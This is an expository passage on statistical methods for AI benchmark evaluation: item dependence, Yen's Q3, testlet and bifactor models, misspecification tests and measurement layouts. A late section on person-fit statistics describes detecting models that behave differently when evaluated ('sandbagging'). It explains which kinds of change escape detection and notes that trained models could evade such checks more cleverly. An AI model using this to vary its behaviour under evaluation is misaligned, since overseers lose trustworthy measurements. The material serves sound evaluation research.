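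Sometimes one result logically limits another. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) gives the example of a health questionnaire, where anyone who can walk several miles can also walk one. An agent task with a separate score for each stage works the same way if the agent can't reach stage three without completing stage two.

### Answer habits in BIG-Bench Hard

Some AI models also favour certain answers whatever the question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* examines the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The study extends the one-parameter model by placing every AI model and item on a two-dimensional map. For a given ability and difficulty, an AI model is less likely to succeed on an item that is farther from it on the map. Items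 close together on the map therefore tend to favour the same AI models.

Within a task, these neighbours often have the same correct answer. In Navigation, the 145 items whose answer is "No" form one cluster and the 105 whose answer is "Yes" form another. The researchers measured how often an item's ten nearest neighbours in its task share its answer, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from shuffled answers and 1 means all ten do. The value was 0.96 for yes-or-no items, 0.89 for true-or-false items and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

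The clearest cases come from Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. The model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. The data record only whether each answer was right, but the obvious explanation is that each model gave the same answer to every item. If so, a model's 250 results show only which answer it always gave. A latent-trait model that treats the 250 items as independent, each with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, would still estimate an ability close to 0 with a standard error of 0.13.

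Part of the clustering depends on how evaluators determine a model's answer. In a separate test with 18 open-weight models and 2,399 multiple-choice items, the researchers picked each model's answer by comparing the probabilities of either the option letters or the full option texts. With identical prompts, clustering by answer was stronger when they used letters. A preference for particular letters can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers reassigned the letters, the models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same letter in 19%. The options stayed in the same order, so the 57% may partly reflect a preference for certain positions.

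### How much information dependence removes

The loss follows from how ability is estimated. Let uᵢ be the residual on item i at the true ability, multiplied by the item's discrimination a. The variance of uᵢ is the item's information, a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. In a long test, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate is approximately the sum of the uᵢ divided by the total information.

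Suppose n items each have information I, and their residuals have an average correlation of ρ. The sum of the uᵢ then has variance nI + n(n − 1)ρI. Dividing by the square of the total information, (nI)², gives the variance of the estimate:

[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / (nI)

The information that the test really provides is the inverse of this variance:

nI / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This is the design effect again, with the whole test as one group and residuals in place of raw results. The effective number of items is n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive. With ρ = 0.01, 100 items are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, 1,000 items to about 91, and no number of items to more than 100.

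The result depends on several assumptions:

- The evaluator knows the item parameters exactly, and the test is long enough for the approximation to hold.
- All items carry equal information, or at least the more informative items are no more correlated than the rest.
- The average correlation stays the same as the test grows.
- The correlation across AI models of the same ability describes the uncertainty about the one AI model being tested.

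The third assumption often fails because new items may come from new sources. The average correlation between items then falls as the test grows, and there is no fixed ceiling.

One run of an AI model gives only one residual per item, so the evaluator can't calculate from that run how the model's residuals are correlated. Instead, the evaluator calculates the correlation across many AI models and treats the tested model as a random draw from those with the same ability. The tested model's particular strengths and weaknesses then count as unknown error. This is reasonable for a typical new AI model, but it overstates the uncertainty for one whose skills are unusually even and understates it for one that has memorised a template.

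### One hundred items in ten groups

One change adds local dependence to the 100-item test from the first recovery study. The AI model still has θ = 0 and every item still has a = 1 and b = 0, but the items now come in ten groups of ten. In each repetition, the simulation draws a number for each group from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adds it to the AI model's ability for that group's items. A draw of +1 makes the chance of success 73% on every item in the group, and a draw of −1 makes it 27%.

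The chance still averages 50%, but it now varies between groups with a variance of 0.043. Each result has a total variance of 0.25, so two results from the same group have a correlation of 0.043/0.25, or 0.17. The variance of the score rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.17, about 2.6, and the true standard error of the estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.32. The software still reports about 0.20 because it treats the items as independent.

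The reported 95% interval contains the true ability whenever the AI model gets 41 to 59 items right. With independent items, that happens 94.3% of the time. With grouped items, the number right has a standard deviation of 8 instead of 5, and the interval contains the true ability about 76% of the time. A bell-curve approximation, which ignores that the number right is a whole number, gives 78%. The 100 grouped items estimate ability as precisely as 39 independent items would. Adding items to the same ten groups could not raise that equivalent number above 58, but adding new groups could.

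The group effects also bias ability estimates toward the middle of the scale. If the items were independent, a model with θ = 2 would have an 88% chance of success on each item. Averaged over the group effects, the chance is only 84%, because a negative effect lowers a high probability more than an equally large positive effect raises it. An evaluator who treats the items as independent, with a = 1, would estimate an ability of about 1.7.

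Discriminations estimated from such data are also wrong, and the direction of the error depends on the grouping. With many small groups, the estimates are about 0.85 instead of 1, because the group effects weaken the relation between ability and success. If all the items come from a single group, the estimates are about 1.41, because the fit combines ability and the group effect into one quantity with a standard deviation of √2. The items are independent given this combined quantity, so no test for local dependence would find a problem. But the estimated ability includes an effect that would disappear with items from another source.

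### Yen's Q3

Psychometricians usually use Q3, a statistic that Wendy Yen introduced in 1984, to look for dependent items. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all test takers, which here are AI models.

Q3 has a negative bias because the residuals use an ability estimated from the same responses. In the one-parameter model, the maximum likelihood estimate makes the expected number of successes equal to the observed number. Each AI model's residuals therefore add up to zero, so a positive residual on one item requires negative ones elsewhere. Because this sum doesn't vary between AI models, the average Q3 for n equally difficult items must be −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for 10 items and −0.01 for 100.

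The same calculation shows that the average Q3 can't measure how much information a test has lost. Suppose an evaluator gives the grouped 100-item test to many AI models with θ = 0. Q3 will be about 0.15 for items in the same group and −0.03 for items in different groups, so it can reveal which items depend on each other. But the average over all pairs is still −0.01, the same as for a test with no groups.

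There is also no universal threshold for a worrying Q3 value. *A Q3-Based Permutation Test for Assessing Local Independence* (2016) describes the common cut-off of 0.2 as arbitrary, because Q3 has no known sampling distribution. Christensen and colleagues found cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7 in published studies. They also simulated locally independent data for tests with 10 to 20 items and 200 to 1,000 people, generating 10,000 datasets for each of 204 combinations of conditions. The largest Q3 that arose by chance was smaller with more people and larger with more items. Subtracting the average Q3 from the largest one, which gives an adjusted Q3, made the results less sensitive to the number of items but not to the number of people.

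They therefore recommend simulating reference values for each dataset. For an AI evaluation, this means fitting the latent-trait model to the real response matrix, simulating many matrices of the same size from the fitted values with independent responses, and refitting the model to each. The real data show evidence of dependence if their largest adjusted Q3 exceeds the largest one in 95% of the simulated matrices. Refitting matters because estimating the abilities causes the bias. The evaluator can also check that the test detects dependence by simulating data that contain it. The software described in *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics* can do this by making the response to one item partly follow the response to another.

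A fixed cut-off for Q3 would work especially badly with few AI models. With the 48 AI models in the MMLU-Pro matrix, chance alone gives each Q3 a standard deviation of about 0.15. The benchmark has 75 million pairs of items, and roughly 6 million of them would have a Q3 above 0.2 even if all items were locally independent.

### Averages close to zero

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports Q3 for five benchmarks, each with results from about 3,500 to 4,700 AI models. With that many models, chance rarely produces a Q3 of 0.2. The fourth column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the factor by which dependence would multiply the variance of an ability estimate if the average Q3 were the true average correlation.

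| Benchmark | Items | Average Q3 | Variance factor if true | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 23 | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 3.6 | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 7.9 | 2.1% |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 10 | 1.1% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 8.3 | 0.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and that only a small share of item pairs, probably those with a common template or topic, are clearly dependent. The averages don't support the first conclusion, because even a correlation of 0.002 across 1,000 items would roughly triple the variance (1 + 999 × 0.002 ≈ 3). The averages also don't show that the variance is this much larger, because estimating ability from the same items forces the average Q3 close to zero whatever the true dependence.

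The share of dependent pairs is more informative, and even 1% can matter on a long benchmark. If 1% of all item pairs in ARC are dependent, the average item has an adjusted Q3 above 0.2 with about nine others. Those pairs would add at least 1.8 to the variance factor, unless negative correlations between other pairs offset them.

The paper also contains an indirect check on the precision of its method, ATLAS, which gives each AI model the items most informative at the model's current estimated ability. The strictest version stops when the reported standard error reaches 0.1. If that figure were right and the errors followed a bell curve, the estimates would differ from the true abilities by 0.08 on average. The true abilities are unknown, so the researchers compared the estimates with ones based on all the items. The average difference was 0.064 on TruthfulQA, but 0.157 on HellaSwag and 0.155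 on WinoGrande, about twice what the reported standard error implies. Dependence may contribute to this gap, and overestimated discriminations may too, because the method selects the items that appear most discriminating.

### Omni-MATH and the difficulty of estimating ρ

An exploratory analysis posted on an online forum estimated the average residual correlation in four ways to measure the information ceiling directly. It used results from 70 AI models on about 1,000 questions from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The last column shows the formula's result for a test of 1,000 questions.

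| Method | Estimated ρ | Ceiling (independent items) | Worth of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, with the wrong bias correction | 0.0391 | 26 | 25 |
| Bias measured from the data | 0.0019 | 518 | 340 |
| Same, with more weight on informative items | 0.0013 | 746 | 430 |
| Fit to how the loss grows with the number of items | 0.0008 | 1,263 | 560 |

The first estimate was wrong because the analyst had corrected Q3's bias using the number of AI models instead of the number of questions. The other three still differ by a factor of more than two because the true correlation is so small that minor choices in the calculation noticeably change the estimate.

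The analyst had hoped to estimate ρ from a pilot of 200 questions before anyone paid for a larger benchmark. With 200 questions, the estimate was 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010, so a ceiling of 400 items was about as plausible as one of 2,000. Adding questions made the estimate more precise, but a pilot limited to 200 would need more AI models to improve it much.

Even the most careful of these figures may be too optimistic about mathematical ability, because the analysis defined ability as whatever best predicts results on Omni-MATH. Anything that affects all of the benchmark's questions therefore counts as ability, as in the test with a single group.

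### Latent-trait models with group effects

When an evaluator knows which items belong together, the most direct remedy is to put the groups into the latent-trait model. Psychometricians call a group of items with a common source a testlet. A testlet model gives each AI model an extra number γ for each group, so its chance of success on an item becomes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ + γ − b)))

The γ values have a mean of zero, and the fit estimates their variance from the response matrix. In the 100-item example, a correct testlet model gives a standard error of about 0.39. This is larger than 0.32 because the model also reverses the compression that turned an ability of 2 into 1.7, which scales up the errors along with the estimates.

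The group effects in the 100-item example, where the variance of γ is 1.0, aren't extreme by the standards of school and psychological tests. *Testlet-Based Multidimensional Adaptive Testing* compares latent-trait models with and without group effects on simulated data where this variance runs from 0 to 1.5. It treats 0.5 and 1.0 as values reported for real tests, and 1.5 as high but not unrealistic. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier psychometric work showing that ignoring such effects makes reliability look higher than it is, which gives a false impression of precision.

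Testlet models need a lot of data. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* tests a way of fitting them on simulated data where the group effects are weak, with a variance of 0.25. With 500 test takers and two groups of items, the errors it lists for nine discriminations in one group have a typical size of 0.14. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of test takers, they would be around 0.46 with 48 AI models, even if the items were grouped correctly.

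An evaluator with fewer AI models can keep the ordinary fit and correct only the standard error. The correction uses the formula for clustered standard errors, but replaces each score's difference from the average with the residual multiplied by the item's discrimination, and replaces the number of questions with the total information. In the 100-item example, the corrected standard error is about 8/25, or 0.32. This method doesn't correct the bias in ability or discrimination, and it is unreliable with few groups.

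When dependence comes from a second ability, researchers usually use a multidimensional model, in which each AI model has several abilities and each item depends on one or more of them. In a common version, the bifactor model, every item depends on a general ability and one specific ability, for example one per benchmark, and the abilities are uncorrelated. Hardy and colleagues preferred this version for the Open LLM Leaderboard. On held-out responses, it ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for a model with only a general ability. Letting the specific abilities correlate improved the fit to the data but reduced the held-out figure to 77%, which suggests overfitting.

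Adding abilities can also improve the fit when the groups are meaningless. The researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random and refitted the models. On one standard measure, the bifactor model's improvement over a single-ability model was still almost half as large as with the real benchmarks. Too many abilities can also cause severe misfit, which Li and colleagues found on all five benchmarks in tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 AI models.

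Some remedies also change what ability means. The BBH study added a term for how well each AI model does on items with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes". Clustering by answer fell from 0.96 to 0.37 on yes-or-no items, and to 0.11 when the term could differ between tasks. The study then ranked the AI models with and without the contribution of these terms. The median change was 61 places, but a Phi model with 3,253 correct answers dropped from 396th to 814th, and a DeepSeek model with 3,239 rose from 344th to 97th.

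It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better. Doing well on items whose answer is "No" may reflect a habit, but it may also reflect real skill if those items require different reasoning. In the test with 18 AI models, the researchers ranked 17 of them by scores based on option letters and by scores based on the full option texts. Adjusting the letter-based scores lowered the correlation between the two rankings from 0.98 to 0.88. The text-based scores don't give the models' true abilities either, so real data can't settle which letter-based ranking is closer to the truth. An evaluator could find out for simulated AI models by giving them known abilities and answer habits, then checking which ranking recovers the abilities.

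## When the data do not follow the fitted model

Grouped items and answer habits are only two of the ways real results can depart from the latent-trait model an evaluator fits to them. A recovery study that simulates its data from the fitted model can't detect any of these mismatches.

Suppose an AI model answers 100 mathematics items and 100 coding items, all with a = 1 and b = 0. Its ability is 2 at mathematics and −2 at coding, so it gets about 88% of the mathematics items and 12% of the coding items right. If the evaluator assumes a single ability, 100 successes out of 200 give θ = 0 with a standard error of 0.14. The evaluator then checks this estimate with a recovery study that simulates an AI model with θ = 0 on all 200 items. The simulated model gets about half of each kind right, the estimates scatter around 0, and about 95% of the intervals contain 0. Yet the estimate implies a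 50% chance of success on each coding item, while the real AI model's chance is about 12%.

The recovery study did not reveal this error because every simulated dataset satisfied the assumption of a single ability. The check that Cong and colleagues ran on language models as graders has the same limit.

### Perfect recovery in four domains

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* reports that the two-parameter model put the items in exactly the right order of difficulty in four domains: language understanding, clinical drug trials, self-driving cars and security products. An item is a whole task, hospital, driving environment or type of attack. The first domain had eight items and the others had six each. The simulations covered 8 to 12 systems, with 200 to 1,000 trials for each pair of system and item.

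The study simulated the data in all four domains from the same two-parameter model that it then fitted. The paper calls this a correctly specified simulation and acknowledges that it favours methods that take difficulty into account. Ranking the tasks perfectly by difficulty was also fairly easy. The two closest language tasks differ by 0.10 in difficulty, and each has 6,000 simulated responses. If the systems' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1, that gap is roughly four standard errors.

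The estimated difficulty values are less convincing than their order. CoLA, a test of judging grammar, has a true difficulty of 0.89 and an estimated one of 0.49. SST-2, a test of judging sentiment in film reviews, has a true difficulty of −0.72 and an estimated one of −1.31. Shifting the zero of the scale and stretching its units by 12% would explain both differences, but a shift and a stretch can reconcile any two pairs of numbers, so checking this explanation requires the other six estimates too.

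The stretch should also make the estimated discriminations about 11% smaller than the true ones. But the four estimates quoted in the paper match the true values to two decimal places, even though random error alone should change most of them by a few hundredths. The quoted figures are probably the true values rather than estimates, and if so, they are no evidence that the method recovers discriminations.

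The study is more informative about simple averages, which depend on the difficulty of the items a system faces as well as on its ability. A system with θ = 2 that faces only items with a = 1 and b = 1 succeeds 73% of the time. So does a system with θ = −0.5 that faces only items with a = 1 and b = −1.5, although its ability is 2.5 units lower. For the security products, where a third of the pairs were missing and one weak product faced only easy attacks, the rank correlation between averages and true abilities was 0.81. Across 150 further conditions, the correlation fell to 0.24 when 70% of the pairs were missing and the weaker systems avoided hard items, but it never fell below 0.77 when pairs were missing at random.

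The two-parameter model's rank correlation stayed at or above 0.993 throughout the sweep. The model corrects for missing pairs by assuming that a product that does well against hard attacks would do even better against easy ones. A real product that specialises in sophisticated attacks and neglects simple ones would break that assumption, but the simulation included none.

### Generating with one model and fitting another

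A misspecification test simulates data from one process and fits a model that makes different assumptions. Suppose, for example, that every item is a four-option multiple-choice question, so even the weakest AI model gets 25% right by guessing, and the rest of the curve follows the two-parameter model with a = 1 and b = 0. An AI model with ability θ = −3 then has a 29% chance of success. An evaluator who ignores guessing and uses the same a and b will estimate its ability as −0.9, and will estimate true abilities of 0 and 2 as 0.5 and 2.3. The estimates keep the AI models in the right order but shrink the gap between the two weaker ones from 3.0 to 1.4.

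An evaluator can build a grid that pairs several such processes with several fitted models. The table lists the errors to expect when there are plenty of data.

| Data generated with | One-parameter model fitted | Two-parameter model fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Equal discriminations | None | None, but more AI models needed for the same precision |
| Unequal discriminations | Predictions too flat for sharp items and too steep for weak ones | None |
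| A guessing floor | Gaps between weak AI models too small | The same, and discriminations of hard items too low |
| Two separate abilities | Ability depends on the mix of items | Ability leans towards the skill that dominates the discriminating items |
| Items on which abler AI models sometimes do worse | Misses every such dip | Misses every such dip, and the item may look merely uninformative |

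Lee and Jo (2026), in *Microstate Response Model*, report numerical results for a larger grid. They took item parameters from PISA, an international school test, so the data resemble pupils' results more than AI evaluations. For each process, they ran 30 simulations of 4,096 students answering 128 items. One of the fitted models was their own, which allows several hidden reasons for a right or wrong answer and so can produce curves of many shapes. The first number in each cell is the typical error (RMSE) in the predicted chance of success on an item, and the second is the RMSE in ability.

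| Data generated with | Two-parameter model fitted | Guessing floor fitted | Flexible curves fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter model | 0.012 / 0.192 | 0.022 / 0.195 | 0.034 / 0.198 |
| Guessing floor | 0.067 / 0.229 | 0.021 / 0.200 | 0.043 / 0.207 |
| Asymmetric curves | 0.041 / 0.197 | 0.045 / 0.202 | 0.035 / 0.195 |
| Mixed shapes from the flexible model | 0.066 / 0.208 | 0.056 / 0.234 | 0.037 / 0.196 |
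| Free-form rising curves | 0.078 / 0.215 | 0.078 / 0.234 | 0.060 / 0.201 |

When the two-parameter model was wrong, its errors in the item curves were three to six times as large as when it was right, but its errors in ability rose by at most 19%. The increase in ability error is small because, with 128 items, most of that error is random. In the guessing row, the RMSE is 0.229 for the wrong model and 0.200 for the right one, so the misspecification adds an error of about √(0.229² − 0.200²) = 0.11. On a benchmark as long as MMLU-Pro, the random error is only about 0.02, so an extra error of that size would make the usual 95% interval miss the true ability of many AI models.

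Fitting a more flexible model does not always help. Lee and Jo's flexible curves had the lowest errors in the bottom three rows, but they did worse than the simpler models when there were fewer students or items. The smallest group in that comparison had 128 students, and many response matrices include fewer AI models than that.

Lee and Jo also simulated tests in which 13 of the 128 items had a dip, meaning that students in some range of ability did worse than less able students. The two-parameter model missed all 13 because its curves can only rise. The flexible model found 92% of the dips, but only because it also reported dips in most of the ordinary items. It also reversed the ability scale in 513 of 810 datasets, putting the weakest students at the top. Requiring abler students to do better on the test as a whole prevented the reversals. The flexible model then found 69% of the dips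 and wrongly reported one in 22% of the ordinary items. It ordered the students about as accurately as the two-parameter model did, so missing the dips had little effect on the simpler model's ordering.

Tests of statistical models built for AI evaluation have mostly used milder mismatches. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) estimates language models' ability from both the correctness of their answers and the length of their written reasoning. One of its simulations generates the answers and lengths from distributions other than those the fitted model assumes. The paper argues that this kind of mismatch changes the estimates by an unknown constant but preserves their order, so it scores recovery by rank correlation. Rank correlation is reasonable for a leaderboard, but not for a claim that an AI model is above or below a threshold, which depends on the value of the estimate.

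Another design increases the mismatch gradually. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes a linear model of how language models' ratings differ from people's, and tests it by fitting it to simulated ratings with a nonlinear term that grows step by step. The fit still recovered the main differences when the nonlinearity was moderate. An evaluator could do the same with the mathematics and coding example. If the true abilities are 0.5 in mathematics and −0.5 in coding, the single ability of 0 overstates the chance of success on coding by 12 percentage points. If they are 2 and −2, it overstates it by 38 points. The evaluator can then check whether the real data show a gap between the two abilities that is large enough to matter.

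### A blind test with 30 invented agents

A researcher who designs both the simulated data and the fitted model knows which mismatches to expect, and may unintentionally choose ones that the method handles well. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, split into two teams to avoid this. Team A invented 30 agents and simulated their results. Team B had to infer each agent's abilities from those results without knowing how Team A had designed the agents.

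The tasks came from a test of object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. An agent in a simulated 3D arena has to reach a reward that may be hidden behind a wall or under a cup. It may fail because it lacks object permanence, or because it forgets where the reward went, can't see small objects, or falls off a ramp.

Team B separated these explanations with a measurement layout, a network of equations that connects an agent's abilities to the demands of each task. The researchers record the demands in advance, such as the distance to the reward, its size and how long it stays hidden. The chance of coping with a demand is usually a logistic function of ability minus demand. When the agent needs all the abilities at once, the layout multiplies these chances, because good memory can't make up for an inability to climb ramps. Since the demands are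 known, the method can estimate one agent's profile without results from any other agent, so it works even when there are few AI models to test. But the estimates depend on the researchers' choice of demands and equations.

Team B knew the test battery but overlooked some features that Team A had used, including the colour of the walls and the type of task. Its descriptions were right for around 75% of the agents. It identified all five reference agents, such as one that succeeded at random half the time, and most of the 11 agents with a single weakness. It missed both agents that imitated object permanence. The other 12 agents succeeded only on certain types of task, and the researchers say that Team B recovered these partially. Even if all 16 agents in the first two groups count as right, reaching 75% requires counting six or seven of these partial matches too. The 75% therefore depends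 on judging how well descriptions agree, and a stricter reader could get a lower figure.

The researchers also compared the estimated abilities with the true ones, after rescaling both to a 0 to 1 scale. They reported the RMSE for all 30 agents and for the 13 that Team A had built only from features in Team B's layout. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the approximate RMSE for the remaining 17.

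| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents with modelled features only | Other 17 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Avoiding lava | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Using platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Using ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

For object permanence and platforms, the error was more than twice as large when the agents depended on features that the layout lacked. For vision and memory, the error was larger for the 13 agents that the layout did fit. The difference for memory is too small to matter, but nearly all of the error in vision came from these 13. The cause may be the agents that succeeded at a fixed random rate. Vision did not affect their results, so even a correct layout could not recover it, and the estimates for two of them stayed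 near 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, where the prior had put them.

Some of the wrong descriptions named a false weakness because the fitted model lacked a relevant feature. Agent 8 usually failed when a wall was very green, but Team B reported a slight problem with lava. Agent 23 could find hidden rewards only in tasks with cups. Team B concluded that it had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms, because the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms.

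Agent 23 also shows that accurate predictions are not enough to validate a profile, because its profile was wrong but predicted almost perfectly. The researchers held back a fifth of the tasks and scored the predictions by their average squared error. Agent 23's profile had an error of 0.012, against 0.250 for always predicting its average success rate. The profile predicted well because platforms and task type went together in the held-back tasks too, but its predictions would fail on a cup task with a platform.

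### Why the imitators went undetected

Agents 15 and 16 had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. This works whenever the reward disappears at its final hiding place. It fails only in some tasks adapted from experiments with chicks, in which the lights go out while the reward is still rolling and it ends up somewhere else.

Those tasks made up 36 of the 586 instances that required object permanence, or about 6%. In the rest, the strategy and the real ability led to the same behaviour. Team B's layout had no term for the strategy, so its estimates of object permanence were high for both agents, and the few failures could pass as noise. More cup tasks would have made this wrong conclusion look more certain. To detect the imitators, an evaluator needs more tasks on which the two explanations predict different results, and a layout that includes both explanations.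 The researchers suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else.

The same difficulty affects any evaluation where a shortcut works on most items, including one where AI models have memorised solutions. A recovery study can reveal it only if someone thinks to simulate an AI model that takes the shortcut, which is more likely if a separate team designs the simulated models.

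### Later measurement layouts

Researchers have since applied the method more widely. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses measurement layouts to estimate how well groups of agents cooperate. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues profiled six AI systems and also checked whether they could recover the known abilities of synthetic agents. They had two language models rate the demands of 19,535 benchmark items and grouped these demands into eight abilities, such as social cognition and planning.

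Their layout has to specify what happens when an AI system is strong on one required ability and weak on another. Suppose an item requires two abilities, and the system is 2 above the demand on one and 2 below it on the other. If strengths offset weaknesses, the average margin is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. If the weaker ability is a bottleneck, the chance is 12%. A setting τ in the layout moves between these extremes, and with τ = 1 the chance is 21%.

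Prunty's group chose τ using the recovery analysis. If the synthetic agents combine abilities by the same rule as the fitted layout, the analysis shows which values of τ allow the method to recover those abilities. It can't show how real AI systems combine abilities. A stronger test would simulate agents with bottlenecks and fit a layout in which strengths offset weaknesses, then simulate agents whose strengths offset weaknesses and fit a layout with bottlenecks.

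The choice of items also limits how well true ability can be recovered. Every item in the battery requires some language ability, but 97% require only the lowest two of five levels. An AI system that handles these easily could have almost any higher level of language ability. The researchers raise this problem and keep the full posterior, so that weak evidence produces a wide interval.

### Real AI models with an instructed trait

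Simulated agents behave only in ways their designers thought of. Evaluators can instead instruct a real AI model to act as if it had a certain level of a trait, then check whether the method recovers that level. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) does this to develop assessments for people. It has a language model play a person with a given skill level and compares assessment methods by how closely they recover that level.

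Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, used instructed traits to test a way of measuring propensities, which are tendencies such as avoiding risk or answering without enough knowledge. The two-parameter model doesn't suit these traits, because both too little and too much can cause failure. Their model therefore gives each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and success is likely only if the AI model's propensity θ lies between them:

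P(success) = A / [(1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))]

The factor A makes the chance equal to 1 in the middle of the interval, and the model also raises the value of a for narrow intervals. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the two-parameter model. In one of the paper's examples, an AI model chooses between a red pot and a blue pot and should take the one with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red causes a failure, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does.

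The researchers gave 12 language models seven versions of a system prompt for each of four traits, from strongly biased one way (−3) through neutral (0) to strongly biased the other way (+3). The models then answered about 250 easy multiple-choice items per trait. For each language model and trait, the paper reports the correlation between the instructed and estimated levels.

| Trait | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | AI models at 0.90 or above |
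|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for red or blue | 0.92 | 0.99 | 12 of 12 |
| Risk aversion | 0.41 | 0.99 | 11 of 12 |
| Introversion | 0.12 | 0.99 | 4 of 12 |
| Answering beyond one's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.99 | 10 of 12 |

The high correlations show that the estimates usually move in the right direction, even though no equation generated the data. But estimates can correlate closely with the instructed values and still differ from them. Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.95 for answering beyond its knowledge, yet its estimated level stayed negative even when the prompt specified a positive one.

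The low correlations are harder to interpret. Nemo, whose correlation for introversion is 0.12, may have ignored the instruction, been unable to follow it, or followed it without the method detecting the change. The researchers favour the first two explanations and suggest using the method to measure how well AI models resist such prompts. That use assumes that the method works, which the instructed levels were supposed to test. In a simulation, a low correlation could only mean that the method had failed. The 0.72 correlation for OpenAI's o1 is a clearer case of failed estimation. At level −3, the estimate was −13.7 with a reported uncertainty of 393, and leaving it out raises the correlation above 0.95.

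The estimates also depend on the limits l and u, which a language model assigned to each item. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the approach to 28 propensities and checked the limits on 8,374 items. One language model wrote each item for an intended interval, and another rated the finished item without seeing that interval. The two intervals were identical for 30.5% of items and within one level of each other at both ends for 83.2%. As the paper notes, this check doesn't estimate the propensity of any AI system. An evaluator could run a misspecification test by simulating responses from the intended intervals and fitting the model with the rated ones. If the rated limits are consistently one level too high, the estimated propensities will be about one level too high as well.

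### Person-fit statistics

An AI model may also depart from the fitted model on only some items, for instance because it behaves differently when it recognises a certain kind of test. Psychologists look for such cases with person-fit statistics, which measure how probable a test taker's pattern of successes and failures is, given their estimated ability.

Suppose an AI model with θ = 0 has a 90% chance of solving each of five easy items and a 10% chance of solving each of five hard ones. Its most likely result is to solve all the easy items and none of the hard ones. An AI model that fails two easy items and solves two hard ones also has five successes, so the one-parameter model gives it the same ability estimate, but its pattern of successes and failures is far less probable. A common statistic, l_z, takes the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracts the value expected at that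 ability, and divides by the standard deviation. It is 1.1 for the first pattern and −3.2 for the second.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested l_z on language models instructed to behave with extra caution during an evaluation. The study calls this sandbagging, a term that usually means deliberate underperformance, although here the instruction made the models look safer than they normally are. In some runs the instruction affected only part of the test, and in others it applied to every item. The researchers flagged a run if its l_z was lower than that of 90% of ordinary AI models, so one ordinary run in ten would be a false alarm. They caught at least 80% of the partly affected runs under every version of the instruction, but only 35% of the runs where it applied to every item.

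A uniform change requires a different test because a latent-trait model can fully account for it. If an instruction adds the same amount to an AI model's θ on every item, the responses have exactly the same probabilities as those of an unaltered AI model with a higher θ, so no statistic based on the response pattern can distinguish the two. The 35% is above the false-alarm rate only because the instructions didn't shift every item equally.

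An evaluator can still detect a uniform change by comparing the new estimate with an earlier one for the same AI model. The uniform instructions raised the estimate by a median of 1.69, and the comparison flagged 84% of those runs. Together, the two tests detected 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. The comparison requires an earlier estimate from when the AI model behaved normally.

A 10% false-alarm rate is also high if altered behaviour is rare. If one run in 100 is altered and the test catches 80% of those, about 12 of every 13 flags will be false alarms. A flag also doesn't reveal the cause, because an honest AI model that is unusually good at one kind of item and bad at another produces an improbable pattern too.

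### Do instructed traits resemble natural ones?

Instructing a model to show a trait at different levels lets the evaluator test a method on real rather than invented behaviour, although the true values are no longer known exactly, as they are in a simulation. Scores for real responses may reflect answer habits, sensitivity to wording and errors by the language model that grades them, even if the evaluator would never have thought to simulate these. A method that still recovers the order of the instructed levels has passed a test that data simulated from the fitted model can't provide.

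The main doubt is that an AI model instructed to show a trait may behave more consistently than one that acquired the trait in training. A prompt that asks for extreme caution can affect every question, while a natural tendency may appear only in certain situations. The items in the propensity study were also easy and designed to bring out one trait at a time, which should make the trait easier to measure than in ordinary use. According to the safety study, AI models trained to behave differently under evaluation could vary their responses more cleverly than prompted ones and be harder to catch. The study's 80% detection rate may therefore overstate how often such models would be caught.

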